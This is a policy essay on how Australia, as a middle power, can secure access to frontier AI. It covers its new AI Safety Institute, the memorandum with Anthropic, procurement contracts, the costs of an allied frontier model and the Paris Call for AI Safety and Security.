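In July 2026 Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, called the new institute "a national testing capability", as Weatherall reported. The phrase describes the institute's plans better than its work so far. The joint tests on languages and agents predate the institute, and in late May the government still described it as "currently being established". By June the institute was sponsoring a forum on AI safety, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

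Australia's AI Safety Institute also advertised for a *Head of AI Safety Research and Testing*, who would design the tests, oversee the analysis, represent Australia abroad and maintain relations with companies and other governments. A team of fifteen can hardly avoid combining these duties in one job, but the tests will suffer if meetings take priority. A separate person for international work would help.

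When ministers announced the institute in November 2025, they also said it would ensure that AI companies comply with Australian law, as Lundie reported. They gave it no powers to do so, and the regulator they announced a year later is better suited to that job. Ayres (2025) promised that the institute would publish research for industry, academics and the public. This work is worth protecting if funding gets tight, because a small institute would earn a reputation with developers and larger institutes by publishing tests that others can repeat.

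### What agreements with developers are worth

On 1 April 2026 Ayres and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a memorandum of understanding. They agreed to technical exchanges with the institute about new capabilities and risks, research on how AI affects the Australian economy, and joint planning for data centres. The memorandum is a statement of intent with no legal effect (Australian Government, 2026), and in it Anthropic did not promise to let Australians test a model before release.

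Anthropic went further in its own announcement, saying it would share its findings on new models, take part in joint safety and security evaluations, and put A$3 million into partnerships with Australian research institutions. It has similar arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, according to GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026). But the memorandum did not give Australia the early access to Mythos that Britain got in April. The memorandum may have helped Australia join the next group of users in June, though nobody has published how Anthropic chose them.

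Britain's experience shows that even a well-funded institute can lose access to new models. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that neither company would give the institute its new models, and that Anthropic had declined twice in a month. The companies were reportedly acting at the White House's request. By October the institute was testing the latest models, but Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

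A small institute should therefore plan most of its work around models that nobody can withhold, which are commercial models already on sale and open-weight models it can download. Early access to other models would be a bonus. Australia can also get information through a memorandum with Britain, which the two governments announced on 25 May 2026. The institutes aim to share what they know about new capabilities and how best to test for them, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Britain probably can't pass on everything it learns about an unreleased model, because developers will want a say in what it shares.

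### Defences that need nobody's permission

A government can repair its own computers without permission from OpenAI or Washington, and patching them would stop many attacks whichever AI model the attacker used. Matching Britain's spending on its £70 million centre for critical infrastructure as a share of GDP would cost Australia about A$65 million, almost nine years of the institute's budget. The government's stocktake of vulnerable systems is due by March 2027, but without money for repairs, it would mostly help attackers who obtained it.

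Leicht thinks middle powers can do most for AI safety by building defences. He expects harm from misuse to appear early in these countries, because their governments have paid less attention to AI and their citizens are rich enough to be worth robbing or blackmailing. He also thinks frightened governments that can't regulate the models will pay for defences instead. Many of these countries are already increasing their military budgets, which could cover the spending. Australia can have both rules and defences, rather than choosing between them as Leicht proposes, because a reporting rule costs so little.

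Contracts can reduce dependence just as cheaply. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, separates three things that can go wrong when a country buys AI from abroad:

- The supplier raises its prices or sells a weaker model than before. A customer who can easily move to a competitor has the best protection.
- Computing becomes scarce and the supplier serves other customers first. Nobody can stockpile AI as they would oil, so the protection is to buy from data centres in several countries, including some at home.
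- The supplier or its government cuts the country off. Leicht thinks no country can remove this risk at a tolerable price, and would protect only the most sensitive services.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ so much in cost. A contract clause protects against the price rise, but not against a US government order that covers every American developer.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that in such contracts governments require AI systems to work with those of competing suppliers and penalise suppliers who lock customers in. It also recommends setting aside money and negotiating with alternative suppliers before anything goes wrong. An Australian agency, for example, could insist that its supplier return its data in a standard format, let it run a different model inside the same software, and tell it in advance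 when the model will change.

These terms will make some purchases more expensive, because suppliers charge less when they expect to keep the customer. Chatham House also warns that a mixture of systems takes more skill to run, and that buying from American, Chinese and European companies at once may make all three sides suspicious. Australia is unlikely to buy from all three, because it has banned DeepSeek from government systems.

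### Public computing and open-weight models

Running a finished model takes far less computing than training one. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht recommends that a middle power buy only enough computing to run its crucial services at home. For Australia, this might mean several shared sets of chips, or the national system that Woodward and Rogoyski estimated would cost up to the low hundreds of millions of US dollars. Researchers could also use such a system when agencies don't need it, which would partly address the complaint that Australia has neglected its supercomputers.

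Japan and South Korea have gone much further. Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors, is developing models for robots and factories on a planned cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's latest chips, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). At US$30,000–50,000 per chip, the cluster would cost US$0.8–1.4 billion, though the newest chips probably cost more. Noetra would still depend on the US government, since Nvidia is an American company. South Korea supports several groups of companies that compete to build national models. Its science ministry counted eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

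Australia could get some of the benefit for much less by adapting open-weight models, for example by training one further on Australian law or clinical records. A hospital or agency using such a model would keep sensitive data on its own machines. This doesn't require a national developer, and Leicht thinks having one can do more harm than good. He fears that ministers who have paid for a national model will keep waiting for it to succeed and put off better measures. They may also make public servants use it. As an example, he jokes that French officials begin every meeting by struggling with a home-grown substitute for Zoom, then phone each other instead.

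Leicht's later essay, *The Moonshot* (2026), argues more broadly against building models that are some months behind the frontier. Leicht reasons that if Washington restricts the best models because they matter so much to security and the economy, a second-best model won't save a country, and if Washington doesn't restrict them, importing them is cheaper. The argument is persuasive about national strategy but weaker about keeping services running. A hospital that lost its transcription software needs a working substitute, even if it is a few months old. Leicht had written a few months earlier that European allies might keep a developer such as France's Mistral in business as a joint fallback.

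### Trading data-centre sites for access

Frontier developers need power and land, and Australia has both. Leicht lists Australia, Canada and Norway among the attractive places to put an allied project's computers. In an interview (Reed, 2026), he says that in the near term he would prefer middle powers to supply what the American AI industry lacks, including data centres, in return for access to models.

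The Australian government seems to take a similar view. In September 2026 its cyber chief pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to train models in Australia "as a matter of urgency", according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026). The parliamentary committee's proposal to give the Signals Directorate early access follows the same reasoning.

No agreement with Australia yet includes such an exchange. The memorandum with Anthropic covers data centres and technical exchanges, but Anthropic's promises on one don't depend on what Australia does about the other. Anthropic agreed to follow the government's expectations for data centres, which it had good reason to do anyway. A proper exchange would specify what Australia gets, such as guaranteed capacity for hospitals and emergency services or time to test each model before release. It would also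 specify what happens if the company fails to deliver.

A company has much more reason to make concessions while it still needs planning approval and a grid connection than after the building is finished. Chatham House therefore advises governments to use energy and location to get their terms when they commit. Britain's Tech Prosperity Deal with the United States, which Leicht considers the closest thing to a good model, had stalled by early 2026, so even a close ally can find this difficult.

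A developer also can't guarantee access that its government may forbid, as the June order showed. To protect against that, the US government would have to sign the access deal too, and even then the promise would be hard to enforce. Trading some land and electricity for access is still worthwhile, provided the host government doesn't also give up rules on power, water or safety.

### An allied frontier model for US$500 billion

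A country can be certain of access to a frontier model only if it owns one. In *The Moonshot*, written in the week of the June order, Leicht estimates that this would cost roughly US$500 billion over four years. He warns that some of his figures could be badly wrong.

| Item | US$ billion over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to voters, industries and regions that might turn against the project | 80 |
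| About 3,000 staff, many of them hired from American developers | 65 |
| Buying the useful parts of existing companies such as Mistral and Cohere | 25 |
| Renting computing until the new data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity and work on the grid | 13 |
| Paying for foreign AI agents to help write the code | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Most of the uncertainty about the cost comes from the chips. Leicht's figures come to US$92,000–100,000 per chip, including its share of the building, which is about two to three times what Woodward and Rogoyski estimate. He added a premium because governments new to building data centres would be bidding against American companies. At Woodward and Rogoyski's price, the chips would cost US$90–150 billion and the whole project about US$300–360 billion. Either version would cost far more than any single middle power could afford.

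Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely members, because he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would risk their relations with Washington. If the three shared the cost by GDP (about US$21 trillion for the EU, 2.3 trillion for Canada and 2 trillion for Australia), Australia would owe about US$39 billion, or A$14 billion a year. The yearly amount is around half a per cent of Australia's GDP and nearly 1,900 times the safety institute's budget. Leicht told Reed that the price would rise by about US$100 billion for every six months of delay, so by December 2026 it would be close to US$600 billion.

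Getting chips would be harder than raising the money. The project would have to buy American chips to compete with American companies, and Washington could refuse to export them. Leicht suggests that the members threaten to withhold things that American chipmakers need, such as the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. This would use up most of the members' bargaining power. Washington could also offer one member a better deal to leave, or retaliate over trade or intelligence. Leicht concludes that the project won't happen, though he thinks it might have a frontier model within about two years of starting if everything went well.

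The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (November 2025) is more hopeful. It proposes that countries it calls "AI bridge powers" pool their computing, researchers and data to build competitive frontier models. The paper argues that they could still afford the training, partly because DeepSeek and Mistral had come close to the frontier cheaply. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher and Turing Award winner, helped write it, along with researchers from the University of Oxford and institutes in France, Germany and Sweden.

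Two of the blueprint's supporting points look weak a year later. One is the low price of Chinese models, which Leicht points out covers only the final training run and not the experiments and staff that led to it. The other is its count of 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That group would include someone born in Toronto who works for OpenAI, and a project would have to pay them to move.

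The third is Europe's planned computing, which *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) valued at more than €20 billion. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from investors. Brookings points out that this is small beside the more than US$700 billion that five American companies were expected to invest in 2026. The blueprint put expected spending on AI infrastructure by all American companies in 2025 at over US$300 billion, so the one-year increase in expected American spending was larger than the whole European plan.

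### Whether to align, pool or concentrate on adoption

Researchers who think an Australian or Canadian frontier model is unrealistic disagree about what to do instead. They differ mainly on how far to trust the United States.

Chatham House considers alignment with one of the two AI powers a reasonable choice, provided that a country gets the terms in writing and keeps enough expertise to leave. Its example is the United Arab Emirates, which gave money and energy and traded away its ambitions for independence in return for access to American models and a very large data centre. The paper, published in February 2026, calls alignment a bet on the superpower's continued goodwill. Washington's order four months later covered all foreigners, so the deal didn't protect the Emiratis either. Australia is already so closely tied to the United States that the useful question is whether it can get any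 guarantees in return.

Brookings proposes sharing more. Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool large training runs, computing, testing and data, but keep control of how they use the results. They would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other places where buyers care who runs the system, and their governments would commit to buying from one another. This would still cost several hundred billion dollars, while Brookings thinks existing European and national funds can provide tens of billions. Brookings gives Australia no particular role, though Australian hospitals and grids would be natural customers.

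Pooling could also annoy Washington. Australia belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on minerals, chips and other AI supplies. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling governments that they could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The department aimed the draft at a rival Chinese organisation and may never have sent it, but Brookings points out that the wording is broad enough to also cover a club of allies.

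The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, suggests a cheaper kind of pooling. Middle powers would use their combined hold over parts of the AI supply chain to negotiate for access, and build their own model only if that failed. Either this coalition or one formed to build a model could collapse if Washington bought off a member, he argues, but this one would not already have spent US$500 billion. He admits that the Netherlands has got little from controlling the world's only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines, because the United States can retaliate in many other ways. He thinks a group could withstand more pressure. This seems the best argument for pooling, although Australia would bring mainly sites, energy and minerals, which other countries can also supply.

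*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* makes a more drastic proposal: siding with China if the United States refuses access. This would put Australia's main military alliance at risk for the sake of models, most of which it can already download.

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the race middle powers can win is adoption, which means putting frontier AI to good use in their governments and economies. Dean Ball has worked on AI policy at the White House, and the plan suits American developers, who would sell the models. It may still be right, because most of the economic benefit of a technology goes to countries that use it well, and Australia would need to adopt AI under any of the other plans. But each service that comes to rely on a foreign model adds to the damage the next order could do. A government that chose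 adoption would therefore need the contracts and fallback hardware more than one that moved slowly.

For a country of Australia's size, the cheap measures are portable contracts, a modest stock of chips and competent testers. These would be useful whether it chose to be a loyal American ally, join an allied project or simply use AI everywhere. Ministers can pay for them now and decide later whether the expensive plans are worth joining.

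### The Paris Call, and how much middle powers can influence

Governments can also try to influence how developers behave by agreeing on common expectations. On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. A day later, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) had added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but not Australia.

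Australia signed the statement at the previous Paris summit, in February 2025, according to the Australian Government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*. Britain refused to sign that statement but signed this one. Australia's absence from this one is a little odd, because its government announced a law with similar aims the next day.

The signatories promised to develop a common framework for testing frontier models, through the international network and other channels, and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promised to be able to shut their models down, even during training, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate". The text is much weaker on incidents. The signatories recognise the value of sharing information and will explore whether a new mechanism would help, so OpenAI could have waited 29 days to report the Medicare breach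 without breaking any of these commitments.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports a French safety group's complaint that the declaration is too weak. It sets no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, although the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a more ambitious global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He wants countries to agree on it within a year.

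Leicht had argued in January that efforts of this kind don't work. The UN can't act against a major power's wishes, he wrote, and most powerful people in AI had probably never heard of an earlier appeal there for international "red lines". He argued that laws that use a country's market to influence foreign companies work best when few people notice them, and AI is now too prominent for that. He also thinks that safety campaigners damage their own cause. American politicians come to see safety as a foreign attempt to govern them, and ministers at home stop listening to people who would use the country's influence for a global mission.

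Some of his critics argue that countries don't have to choose between national interest and global safety. Oladimeji, writing about Nigeria in an online discussion of the essay, argues that an official who understands how AI can be misused will protect citizens better and also have more to contribute to international negotiations. This fits Australia's experience quite well, since the testers who could have helped Services Australia in September would also give other countries in the network a reason to listen to Australia.

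*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that the United States and China can't verify each other's claims about their AI systems, because nobody can easily see how an advanced model works. Power therefore moves towards whoever runs the certificates and audits that people trust, and a technically capable middle power could do this. However, Britain's access to new models lapsed at the White House's request, even though it probably has the best testers of any middle power. Washington and Beijing would also both have to want an outside auditor, and so far neither has signed even the Paris Call.

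Leicht seems right that middle powers can't make the United States accept limits on its developers. But his objection to spending scarce influence is a weak argument against the Paris Call, because two of the leading American developers have already signed it. The signatories agreed to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. An Australian regulator could quote this commitment to OpenAI and Anthropic whether or not Australia joins. The declaration is still open to new signatories, and joining would commit Australia to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers, which its own announcement left out.
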